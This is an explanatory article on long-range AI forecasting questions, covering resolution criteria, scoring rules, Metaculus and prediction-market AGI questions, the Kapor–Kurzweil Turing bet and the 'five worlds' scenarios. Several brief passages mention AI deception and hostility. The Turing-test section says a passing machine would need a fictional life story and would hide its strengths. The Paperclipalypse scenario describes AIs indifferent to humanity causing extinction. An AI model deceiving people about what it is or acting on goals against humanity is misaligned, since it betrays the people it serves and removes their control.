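# Long-range forecasts about the outcomes of advanced AI: how the questions are resolved, what evidence counts, and how markets price them

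## How forecasting questions are written, resolved and scored

Long-range forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence are estimates, usually stated as probabilities, of how the technology will affect the world over the coming decades. Some concern dates, such as the year in which artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work) arrives. Others concern consequences, including human extinction. The figures come from online forecasting platforms, surveys, tournaments and betting markets, where prices are read as probabilities. Forecasters mostly practise on nearer events, such as elections, court rulings and inflation figures. They use the same methods for long-horizon questions, which are due to resolve ten years or more after they are asked.

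### From title to outcome

A forecasting question has a title and resolution criteria, the written rules on what must happen, by when and according to which source. The criteria settle the question, because a title alone leaves too much open. Users of Metaculus, a website that collects and scores probability forecasts, gave their odds on "Will Russian troops enter Kyiv, Ukraine before December 31, 2022?", and the criteria set a threshold of 100 soldiers. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" A press release, a testing permit and a paying passenger could each count as expansion, and they may come months apart.

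Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell question writers to define their terms, think through edge cases, name a fallback source and move lengthy detail into fine print. They also recommend a test from the political scientist Philip Tetlock: a genuine clairvoyant who read the question should be able to look into the future and say definitively whether the criteria had come true. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" does poorly on this test, since it is unclear how anyone would define such a goal or tell it from another kind. Metaculus suggests breaking a question like that into several narrower, testable ones, though these may drift from what people wanted to know. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, an article from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, calls a question "misaligned" when its wording departs from its intent,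 even if the wording is precise.

Once a question opens, Metaculus discourages changes to it, because people have already forecast on the old wording. Forecasting ends on the closing date. The resolution date is the author's guess at when the answer will be known, unless the criteria specify one.

The resolver, which can be a person, panel or platform, then applies the criteria and declares the outcome. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, only the site's administrators can resolve questions, and they use the criteria without the background text except in rare or older cases. Under its guidelines, Metaculus rejects questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the subject is important enough. For questions that might rank in the top 1% by impact, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council of one or more named people with authority to resolve them.

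Some troops had clearly entered Kyiv, and the number had probably passed 100, but the administrators found no clear evidence that it had, so they resolved the question as "Ambiguous". They could not leave it open until December in the hope of a clearer case, because the doubt about February had ruled out No. With only Yes and Ambiguous possible, forecasters would have had a reason to raise their probabilities. Metaculus therefore requires every binary question to have a clear route to both Yes and No.

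Since April 2023 the site has labelled a question "Ambiguous" when the facts are unclear and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question is not. "When will a fusion reactor reach ignition?" fits the "Annulled" label because researchers define ignition differently for different fusion methods. Both labels cancel the question and no one is scored, so "annulment" can refer to either.

### Platforms and markets

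Metaculus users state probabilities, and the site publishes their median, with more weight on recent forecasts. On a prediction market, people instead buy and sell event contracts, which typically pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 12 cents implies a probability of roughly 12%. Manifold runs such markets with play money, while Kalshi and Polymarket use real money. A Metaculus user can state 3% on a question about 2100 without putting up money, but a trader who agrees has to tie up funds. *Scoring Rules*, a guide to the subject, lists discouraging long-term forecasting as a drawback of scoring people by profit.

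Money also affects how questions are resolved. Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* explains that the exchange resolves its own markets by applying each contract's terms to information from a named source, usually within hours. A platform that only scores forecasts can drop a failed question, but an exchange still has to distribute the money it holds for traders. If missing data make the outcome impossible to determine, Kalshi sets what its rules call "a fair payout allocation" between the two sides.

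Polymarket relies on outside participants to decide how its markets resolve. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond through UMA's Optimistic Oracle, a blockchain system, and the proposal stands unless another participant challenges it within a set period. After a challenge, holders of UMA's token vote. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) describe the best-known dispute in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* It concerned whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He came to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders considered this a suit, while others objected that the outfit lacked a tie or a matching set. The market had more than $200 million in trading volume, and the token holders resolved it to No.

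A forecasting question can fail because of its structure as well as its wording. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) records that the 2024 World Blitz Championship in chess ended with two declared winners, Carlsen and Nepomniachtchi, but Polymarket's framework allowed only one outcome to be "True".

### Scoring a probability

When a question resolves, the forecast gets a score. Write q for the stated probability and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not. The Brier score is (q − y)², so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is 0 for a perfect forecast and falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. Some authors flip its sign and treat it as a penalty. scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* notes that another version of the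 Brier score, which sums over all possible answers, gives exactly double for a yes-or-no question. Anyone comparing Brier scores across studies has to check which version each one used.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster expects the best score by stating the probability they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes an obvious alternative that lacks this property, which is to award points equal to the probability placed on the correct answer. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes a fair die has a 17% chance of showing a six would average 0.80 points by stating 5% but only 0.72 by stating 17%.

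A forecaster who believes that an event has a 10% chance of happening expects to receive the penalty for "happens" one time in ten and the penalty for "does not happen" nine times in ten.

| Stated probability | Brier if it happens | Brier if it does not | Expected Brier | Expected log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.130 | 0.441 |

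Lower is better in every column, and under both rules she gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. Under the Brier score, if she believes the probability is p and states q, her expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Her forecast doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ in which misstatements they penalize most. If a forecaster believes an event has a 10% chance, stating 1% worsens her expected Brier score only slightly, from 0.090 to 0.098, much less than stating 30% would. Under the logarithmic score, stating 1% is worse than stating 30%. This matters a good deal for rare disasters, because the Brier score barely separates a forecaster who states one in a hundred from one who states one in a thousand. Metaculus prefers logarithmic scores because they are more sensitive below 10% and above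 90%. However, the site accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, so a user who thinks an event is less likely than one in a thousand cannot enter that belief.

A question with a deadline, such as whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, can resolve Yes early but No only at the end. If the score covered only the time up to resolution, a user could gain by starting at nearly 100% and lowering the forecast later. Metaculus removes this advantage by averaging scores over the question's whole scheduled life and entering zeros for the time after an early resolution.

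### Calibration, and why one event proves little

Forecasts are calibrated when events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, and it isn't enough to show skill. Someone who knows that 29% of the questions in a set resolve Yes can be perfectly calibrated by forecasting 29% for every question, but those forecasts don't show which questions are more likely to resolve Yes.

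Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, separate the two qualities by a standard split of the Brier score. They sort forecasts into ten bins by stated probability and compute

Brier = calibration error − refinement + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin. Refinement measures how far the observed frequencies in the bins are from the overall rate of Yes. Uncertainty depends only on that overall rate. About 29% of their questions resolved Yes, which gives an uncertainty of 0.207, the same as the Brier score of a forecaster who always says 29%. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the AI models they tested, had a calibration error of 0.013 and a refinement of 0.085, for a Brier score of 0.134.

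Scores on a single event can't reliably show which forecaster is better. Suppose one forecaster gives 10%, another gives 20%, and the event does not happen. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.04, so the lower forecast scores better. But it would do so 80% of the time even if the true probability were 20%. Someone who initially thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right, and considered no others, should now put 53% on the lower one. If the event had happened, they should put 67% on the higher one.

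Adding questions only slowly makes it easier to tell which of two forecasters is better. Over 50 independent events that each have a 10% chance, a forecaster who always says 20% still gets a better Brier score than one who always says 10% about one time in eight. In *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, Bosse (2023) drew true probabilities at random, had a perfect forecaster state them exactly, gave rivals versions with added noise, and ran the contest 1,000 times. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard significance test identified the perfect forecaster less than half the time. With 50 questions, the noisiest rival beat the perfect forecaster in about 8% of runs, and a rival with half as much noise, who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average, did so in about 24%. Real questions overlap in subject, so real contests provide less information than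 these simulations. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one.

### How often careful questions still fail

Because so many questions were needed, Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch automated both the writing and the resolving. Their AI agents researched current events on the web and drafted 14,073 questions. Other agents then checked each draft for quality, ambiguity and whether a machine could resolve it. Once they had filtered the drafts and removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, all due to resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025. In January 2026, three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro resolved them, and Claude Opus 4.5 settled the 131 on which the three disagreed.

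An expert forecaster then resolved 100 of the questions, chosen at random, by hand. Three should have been annulled, and the automated resolver missed two of these. It also gave the wrong answer on two others, for four errors in all. From these counts, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the questions needed annulment (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%) and that the resolver was wrong on 4.9% (1.6% to 9.8%).

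They compare their annulment rate, three in 100 questions, with about 8% on Metaculus and claim better quality than human authors achieve. The sample is too small to support that claim, since 8% lies inside their own interval. Outside forecasters who read 149 of the questions rejected 12 (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. It is safer to conclude that a few per cent of questions fail even after heavy filtering and with at most about three months to run. All three annulments came from missing data. A US government shutdown had halted one series, and in the other two cases the named source did not publish the required figure.

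Polymarket's records cover far more questions, though simpler ones. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, examined 802,863 resolved contracts. Traders had challenged the outcomes of 1,634 (0.31%) of the 529,408 contracts that had a dispute log. This low rate is a poor guide to questions about society in 2050, because repeated templates make up 83% of the whole sample and 343,098 contracts are only about whether a cryptocurrency rises or falls within fifteen minutes. The odds of a dispute were about five times as high for contracts with no identifiable source as for those that used a mechanical data feed, and 23% higher for each extra school grade of reading difficulty.

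These correlations do not make individual disputes predictable. When Wen and colleagues gave language models only the rules and dates of Polymarket events, the best model distinguished disputed from undisputed events with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that disputes come mainly from later developments, such as conflicting reports or late confirmation. Clear drafting probably lowers the risk, but a question's author cannot foresee all of these developments.

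### What distance adds

Long-range forecasts are scored too late to help forecasters improve or to help people decide now whose forecasts to rely on. Even someone who answers a hundred questions about 2070 will get no scores on them until then. Superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, earned that record mostly on questions that resolved within a year or two.

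A question's wording and sources can also go out of date. In 2016 two parties bet on whether restaurants would be selling a cultured-meat dish for under $100. By late 2021, according to Rethink Priorities, it was unclear what the bet meant by "regularly sell" or even "restaurant", so an arbiter had to decide. A Metaculus question on the 2022 price of ransomware kits relied on a Microsoft report, but when the report came out it no longer included that figure. These problems arose after five years and about one year respectively, and many AI questions run for several decades.

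Finally, some outcomes, such as human extinction, would leave nobody to resolve the question as Yes and nobody to pay or collect on the contract.

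## Questions about when advanced AI arrives, and how their wording aged

Questions about the world after AGI usually need a starting date. One on Metaculus is about how many months will pass between the creation of a "weak" AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Another is about how many years will pass between a successful Turing test, in which a machine passes for human in conversation, and an AGI system. Both counts start only when an earlier event has officially happened, so any fault in the criteria for that event also affects the count. If a stray requirement delayed the official arrival of weak AGI by three years, the number of months to superintelligence would be too low, and could even be negative.

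### What the two Metaculus questions require

Two Metaculus questions supply many of the arrival dates that people quote. A user of the site, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, posed the older one in January 2020. Its original wording survives in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. To count, a single unified software system must be able to do four things, all of which a typical college-educated person could supposedly do with ease:

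- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award in an annual chatbot contest;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as WinoGrande, where the solver needs common sense to work out what an ambiguous word refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of that year's students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, from about 2015 to 2020, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
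- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

"Unified" rules out a bundle of four specialised programs. The system should be able, for instance, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or identify objects while it plays. A demonstration of such a system resolves the question, as does a "confident credible statement by its developers". In the original text, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing would decide disputes by majority vote.

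By March 2023 Metaculus had retitled the question to refer to "weakly general AI". It kept the four tests, but the text no longer called a system that passed them an artificial general intelligence. The 2020 forecasts and later ones therefore concern the same tests, despite the change of name.

The newer question, on the "first general AI system", sets a higher bar: its tasks need only be ones that at least some humans can complete. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves most of its text as it stood in March 2026. Again a single unified system must do four things:

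- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio, and the judges have instructions to ask hard questions and expose the machine;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 car, or something equivalent, when given suitable robotic hardware and instructions written for people;
- average at least 90% across all the tasks in a question-and-answer dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, usually called MMLU;
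- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, where only the first answer counts and the code has to pass every test case.

The Turing test and the model car each require only one demonstration, and a sufficiently similar test or task also counts. Metaculus' administrators decide whether a Turing test was well designed.

### Which clauses systems have met

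In February 2026 the business scholar Ethan Mollick wrote that AI had met three of the four conditions for weakly general AI. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-3 with meeting the Winograd condition, GPT-4 the SAT condition and GPT-4.5 the Turing test condition, which left only the Atari game. He is probably right that the models have these abilities, but he is too generous in judging that they meet the criteria.

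The Turing clause is the most doubtful because it depends on a contest that changed format and has since ended. According to *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, the organisers of the first contest recruited ten judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose them for having no special expertise in computer science. They also restricted the test, since no program of the time had a chance of passing the full version. The 2018 final was much harder. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes four rounds in which each judge questioned one bot and one human for 25 minutes, and a bot had to fool half the judges to win silver. The 2019 contest, the last one, did not use judges of this kind.

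Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) depended directly on the prize, but it opened in September 2021, after the last contest. Five people forecast, with a median of July 2031, and Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous" 33 days after it opened. The weakly general AI question survives because its wording covers any test "of the type" that would win the medal, but somebody has to decide which type that is. Metaculus' administrators looked at old transcripts, saw that judges had put Winograd-style puzzles to the bots, and concluded that the clause means an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges.

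The result for GPT-4.5 does not fit that reading. In a March 2025 experiment, participants took GPT-4.5 for the real person 73% of the time, but each conversation lasted five minutes. Traders discussing the result under Manifold's *AGI When?* doubted that it was good evidence about a serious test. One pointed out that judges guessing at random would be right half the time, so judges who picked the machine 73% of the time did worse than chance. Another took a "high quality" test to mean one with AI experts as judges, people with science doctorates as the human participants, and interviews lasting hours. A commenter on *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* accepted that machines had passed the test as Turing defined it, but still thought the stricter Metaculus version was more useful.

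AI models probably met the Winograd clause later than Mollick suggests. OpenAI reported less than 78% on WinoGrande for GPT-3 and 87.5% for GPT-4, both short of the required 90%. Newer models have very likely passed 90%, but developers now seldom report the benchmark.

GPT-4 did well on the SAT. The limit of ten exams in the training data is harder to apply, because developers don't publish full lists of what they train on and a large scrape of the web presumably contains more than ten SAT papers. The author seems to have had in mind a system that learned mathematics from other material and then took the SAT as an unfamiliar test. A strict reading of the limit could disqualify a model that would have done just as well without those papers, and outsiders can't check whether it would have.

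The remaining test is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a well-known challenge for AI when the question opened. Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (2017) stopped taking forecasts in August 2018, when the median was June 2019. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which allows less than 30 minutes of learning, was still open in November 2025. The developers of today's leading models have little commercial reason to meet this clause, and the same system must also pass the other three tests. Commenters on *Is weakly general AI already possible* foresaw the problem. One joked that a system limited to text might fail only because it couldn't play the game. Another said that most of the remaining uncertainty was about when a company would consider it worthwhile to try.

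The newer question has aged in a similar way. Google reported 90.0% on MMLU for Gemini Ultra in December 2023, so that clause was met early. Developers now rarely publish APPS scores, and a system could be well past the threshold without anyone having run the test. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers then revised. No regular contest covers the two-hour Turing test or the model car, so someone would have to stage each one. The car clause also depends on a commercial kit, and the question's link to the assembly guides now goes to an archived copy.

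### How the medians moved

Forecasts of when weakly general AI would arrive moved much earlier in the question's first years. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives a median of about 2050 in early 2020, which later moved to October 2042 and, about a year after that, to January 2026. That month has passed and the question is still open. Dated copies of the question pages show much smaller changes since the start of 2025.

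| Copy | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 22 February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| Metaculus, 18 July 2025 | May 2027 | |
| Metaculus, 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | |
| Metaculus, 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Longterm Wiki, 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| Metaculus, 26 July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The last row is less certain than the others, because another reading of Metaculus' question list from the same date gives August 2028 and October 2032. The median for weakly general AI was about five or sixteen months later in July 2026 than in August 2025, depending on the reading. It moved later even though AI systems, which had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, kept improving.

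Some of the delay would have happened without any news. In August 2025 the community put a 25% chance on a date before 9 January 2026, 50% on one before 19 April 2027 and 75% on one before 5 June 2030. Suppose a forecaster held that view and had learned by 9 January only that the question was still open. She would drop the 25% she had put on earlier dates, and her new median would be the date that splits the remaining 75% in half, which is the old 62.5% point. If she had spread her probability evenly between April 2027 and June 2030, that point would fall in November 2028, nineteen months later than her old median. By this standard, even August 2028 is early for a forecast made in July 2026, and September 2027 would mean that the news had made forecasts considerably earlier.

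The wording also helps explain why the question was still open. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of the requirements for *Montezuma's Revenge* and a unified system. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* calls the Turing test the hardest of the four clauses, because it is the only one in which an opponent can look for weaknesses and exploit them. The paper describes a system meeting the criteria by July 2024 as hard to imagine, although the community gave that a 25% chance at the time.

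It is harder to tell how much of the median comes from the wording. If obstacles specific to the older question were keeping its median from moving earlier, progress in AI should have shifted the newer question's median more. The first reading for July 2026 fits this. It puts the newer question's median about twenty months earlier than in February 2025, and the older question's less than two months earlier. The other reading does not show this pattern. People have also long suspected that many forecasters ignore the criteria and give a date for whatever they understand by AGI. The "key factors" that users vote on don't help settle this. In March 2026, for example, the page for the first general AI system labeled a loss of funding for AI companies "Earlier".

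Two other Metaculus questions about Turing tests provide a cleaner test of wording. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) asked about one particular two-hour test, and in October 2025 the site's forecasters gave an 85% chance that a machine would pass it in time. At about the same time, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (Metaculus, 2022) had a median of May 2029, which implies a chance of around 55% before 2030. That is a large gap, about 30 percentage points, for two descriptions of much the same feat. The definition may not account for all of it, because different people answered the two questions, 525 in one case and 175 in the other.

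### Leaving the decision to named people

Some question writers avoid lists of tests by letting a named person's opinion settle the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*. Its question 51, as described in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, was whether Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The tournament also included a question with fixed criteria, among them a two-hour adversarial Turing test.

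Forecasters on question 51 have to estimate both whether AGI will exist and whether Bostrom will say so. He might be slow to commit, or might come to think that the term no longer has a definite meaning. He could also say that AGI exists because of a system that others find unimpressive. A forecast of 1% therefore can't be read directly as a 1% chance of AGI, although it is presumably low mostly because forecasters doubted that the technology would come so soon.

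The best-known wager of this kind, which relies on a panel, began in 2002, when the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stakes at $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Kapor argued that much of human knowledge is tacit and comes from having a body, feelings and a life among other people. He thought a machine that learned from books would lack this unwritten knowledge, and a smart judge could find the gap. Kurzweil thought that exponential progress in computing and brain scanning would let engineers recreate the brain's methods well within thirty years. He also held that no set of simple tricks could get a machine through a properly designed test.

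*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules. A committee of three runs the contest: Kurzweil or someone he designates, Kapor or someone he designates, and a third member whom those two choose. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, picks a third member with a middle-ground position. The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text for two hours each, so one trial includes 24 hours of interviews. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two foils.

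These rules are far more detailed than anything in the Metaculus questions, but they don't state how many of a session's three or more trials the computer has to pass. Suppose a machine is so humanlike that the judges can only rank the candidates at random, and each judge marks the lowest-ranked one as the machine. Counting the possible rankings gives the machine a 9 in 16 chance, about 56%, of passing a single trial. With three independent trials, it would have a 92% chance of passing at least one, a 59% chance of passing two or more, and an 18% chance of passing all three. So the committee's decision on how many passes to require could matter more than the quality of the machine. The number of sessions also matters, because members can call for extra ones before 2029 and each gives a computer another chance.

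The definition of a "Human" in the rules of Kapor and Kurzweil's bet has aged oddly. It means a person whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machine intelligence, for example by using an external computer. This probably seemed a sensible way to exclude cyborgs and cheating in 2002. Read literally in 2029, it could exclude anyone who habitually thinks with a chatbot, and the committee may struggle to find judges and foils who qualify. Kapor and Kurzweil can fix this by agreement, because the rules let them change a provision that proves inconsistent, unfair, infeasible or contrary to Turing's intent. The committee can make such a change only if one of them is unavailable.

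Traders have worried about a more practical problem. One argued in the comments on *AGI When?* that no company will train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test demands, so Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the bet. Kurzweil noted in 2002 that the machine would need a fictional human life story. It would also have to hide its strengths. Steve Worswick, whose bot Mitsuku won the Loebner bronze medal in 2018, gave the example that a machine asked for the population of Norway would give itself away with an exact answer, whereas "no idea" sounds human. The traders also discussed whether one of the two men might concede without a test. These concerns may explain why Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, which depends on the Long Now Foundation's announcement, stood at 60% in July 2025, compared with the 85% on Metaculus three months later. The Manifold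 market is small, though, so its price is weak evidence.

### Fixed tests and judges compared

Fixed tests are meant to be precise, as a score of 90% on a public dataset is, but most of the clauses that remain open are imprecise, so Metaculus administrators have to interpret them. They decide what a Loebner-type test is, which Turing tests are well designed and what counts as equivalent to a model Ferrari. Forecasters on either question are therefore betting partly on the opinions of a small group, without having been told who is in it or how they will decide. The Kapor and Kurzweil rules at least specify who will choose the judges and which side each committee member represents.

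A judge can assess whether a system is AGI more relevantly than a fixed list of tasks can. The Metaculus questions use tasks that looked like good signs of general ability in 2020, and systems then learned to do several of them without becoming what most people would call AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* resolves Yes if the system that settles the newer Metaculus question does not seem general enough to the market's creator to be AGI. Traders put the chance at 76%, and although only a handful took part, the worry is reasonable. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* explains that even people who agree to define AGI as matching humans at most tasks can dispute which tasks count and which humans set the standard. A judge can weigh those matters with the actual system at hand, but forecasters have to guess at the judge's standard,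 which may shift as AI becomes familiar.

The tests and products that questions rely on can become unavailable before the questions resolve, and so can the people named to judge them. Within a few years of the questions' opening, the Loebner Prize ended, WinoGrande fell out of use and a hobby kit was archived. Kapor and Kurzweil provided for substitute judges in 2002, and if the foundation has to appoint one, it must look for someone who shares the absent man's views. For a question that could stay open until 2100, a single named philosopher is a poor choice of judge unless the criteria also say who takes over. A panel that decides by majority, which some surveys use, also needs successors but does not depend on one person's health or temperament.

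Developers can game a benchmark by training on it or on material close to it, and Sarma and colleagues point to documented contamination across widely used test suites. The limit on SAT papers was meant to prevent this, but outsiders can't enforce it. Developers have a simpler way to game the older Metaculus question, because a credible statement from them is enough to resolve it. That gives a company some of the power it has over contracts that pay out when it announces AGI. Questions settled by judges carry a different risk, which is that the judges may be partial. The market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 required agreement among "industry experts", and a trader rejected this, arguing that such experts are biased. Kapor and Kurzweil reduced the temptation to be partial by giving the stakes to charity and balancing the committee, although both charities have obvious ties to the men who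 chose them.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber's principles for awarding prizes also apply to forecasting questions. According to the summary in the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, an award should follow the spirit of the rules rather than the letter, the public should be able to inspect the result, and the winner should have to meet an absolute standard rather than just beat the other entrants. The Loebner Prize failed on the last point because it gave Mitsuku a medal even though every expert who read the transcripts could see that it fell far below the silver standard. The Metaculus questions do have an absolute standard, but following the spirit of their rules is a problem, because relaxing the Atari clause now would be unfair to forecasters who chose later dates because of it.

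## Questions about extinction, catastrophe and dystopia

Deciding whether AGI has arrived requires judging what a machine can do, while deciding how things turned out afterwards also requires judging whether the result is good. The answer to Metaculus' *Will there be a positive transition*, a question about the move to a world with AI far smarter than people, depends heavily on what "positive" means. The median of its 387 forecasters was 50%, which is hard to interpret. They may have thought good and bad transitions equally likely, meant different things by "positive", or had no idea.

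Some question writers try to be more definite by describing several complete futures and asking which one will come about. Others count the dead.

### Five worlds as answer options

The best-known set of futures comes from a blog post by two computer scientists. Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI*, describe these possibilities:

- **AI-Fizzle.** Progress runs out of steam fairly soon, or AI stays too expensive to replace people in most jobs. It still matters, but as with nuclear power, most of the early promise goes unrealized.
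- **Futurama.** AI brings a revolution on the scale of the industrial or information revolutions. Systems do many experts' tasks at a small fraction of the cost, people go on using them as tools, and on the whole humanity gains a great deal.
- **AI-Dystopia.** The technology is much the same as in Futurama, but it changes life markedly for the worse. Surveillance grows, a tiny elite gets rich while masses of people lose their jobs, and rulers no longer depend on human subordinates who might refuse an order.
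- **Singularia.** AIs improve themselves without needing human data, hardware or energy, and they act on goals of their own. They treat people as benevolent gods would and provide unlimited abundance.
- **Paperclipalypse.** AIs as capable as those in Singularia are hostile or indifferent to people, and humanity dies out. The name refers to an imagined AI that cares only about making paperclips.

Two technical assumptions partly determine which world results. If AI stalls, the result is AI-Fizzle. If it keeps advancing but people still direct it, the result is Futurama or AI-Dystopia. If it advances and no longer needs people, the result is Singularia or Paperclipalypse. The worlds within each pair differ in how well things go for humanity. This is easy to judge for Singularia and Paperclipalypse, where the outcomes are abundance and extinction, but much harder for Futurama and AI-Dystopia.

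Aaronson and Barak took their format from Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 named five worlds that correspond to possible answers to open problems in the theory of computation. Those answers exclude one another, so exactly one of Impagliazzo's worlds has always been the real one. Aaronson and Barak point out that their AI worlds are different. They are extreme cases, the real future could be a mixture or something else entirely, and humanity could move from one world to another. The same future could even be Futurama to some people and AI-Dystopia to others. That is fine in an essay meant to make people's assumptions explicit, but awkward in a list of answers that a resolver has to choose from.

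Readers of the post soon found futures that did not fit its categories. The physicist John Preskill asked about a world in which everyone becomes a cyborg. Aaronson replied that it probably belonged under Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one considers cyborg life heaven, hell or neither. Another reader, Isaac Grosof, cared less about whether humans survive than about whether any beings lead joyful lives. He would call a future in which happy machines replace humanity Singularia, although the post's definition would make it Paperclipalypse.

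The list also has no obvious place for AIs that take control and keep people alive without being especially kind to them.

### Three sets of resolution rules

At least three public questions use the five worlds as answer options. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) is due to resolve on 1 January 2050. The other two are play-money markets on Manifold that run until 2150. The site's moderators decide the outcome of *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, and the market's creator decides the outcome of *Which AI future will we get?*

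| | Metaculus | Manifold, moderators' market | Manifold, creator's market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 1 January 2050 | 2150 | 2150 |
| Resolver | Site administrators | Moderators at the time | The market's creator |
| Basis | The question's written criteria | Moderators' opinions | The creator's judgement, with the market price as a guide |
| If no world fits well | Administrators can annul | No stated rule | Closest option, or a split between options |

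The most unusual rule is the creator's plan to treat the market's probabilities as a Schelling point, an answer people can settle on because each expects the others to choose it too. This makes the market partly circular, because the outcome traders are trying to predict is supposed to follow their own trading. Someone who is sure in 2149 that she lives in an AI-Dystopia should still buy Futurama if she expects the final price to favour it. The creator can overrule a price that looks mistaken or manipulated, but then traders have to predict the creator's opinion instead. The market's description calls it "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market".

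The option to split the outcome makes the price harder to interpret. If the creator resolves the market as 60% Futurama and 40% AI-Dystopia, each Futurama share pays 60% of its full value. A price of 60% could mean that traders think Futurama has a 60% chance, or that they are certain the market will resolve as about 60% Futurama.

The moderators' market avoids the circularity. Its description quotes the essay at length, which gives the moderators more guidance than a one-line label would, but it doesn't say how to combine their opinions if they disagree. Most of the people who will moderate Manifold in 2150, if the site still exists, have not been born yet, so traders have to guess at the moderators' values as well as the state of the world.

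One trader joked that in an AI dystopia, the creator would be forced to resolve the market as Singularia. A resolver living under an oppressive regime may indeed not be free to call it oppressive, and the same could be true of Metaculus' administrators in 2050.

### A mixed future in 2050

Suppose that in 2050 AI systems diagnose most illnesses and design drugs that sell for a few dollars. Governments and companies use other AI systems to monitor almost everyone's movements and messages, and three in ten people who want a job can't find one.

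AI has changed too much in this world for AI-Fizzle to apply. People still own and direct the systems, which appears to rule out Singularia and Paperclipalypse. Futurama and AI-Dystopia both fit, because Aaronson and Barak list wider access to healthcare among the benefits of the first, and surveillance and mass job losses among the harms of the second. The short labels on Manifold don't determine which of the two applies, since AI can produce both "great advances" and "great harm" in the same civilization. Forecasters on Metaculus rated these two worlds the most likely of the five in July 2025, so the overlap isn't limited to unlikely futures.

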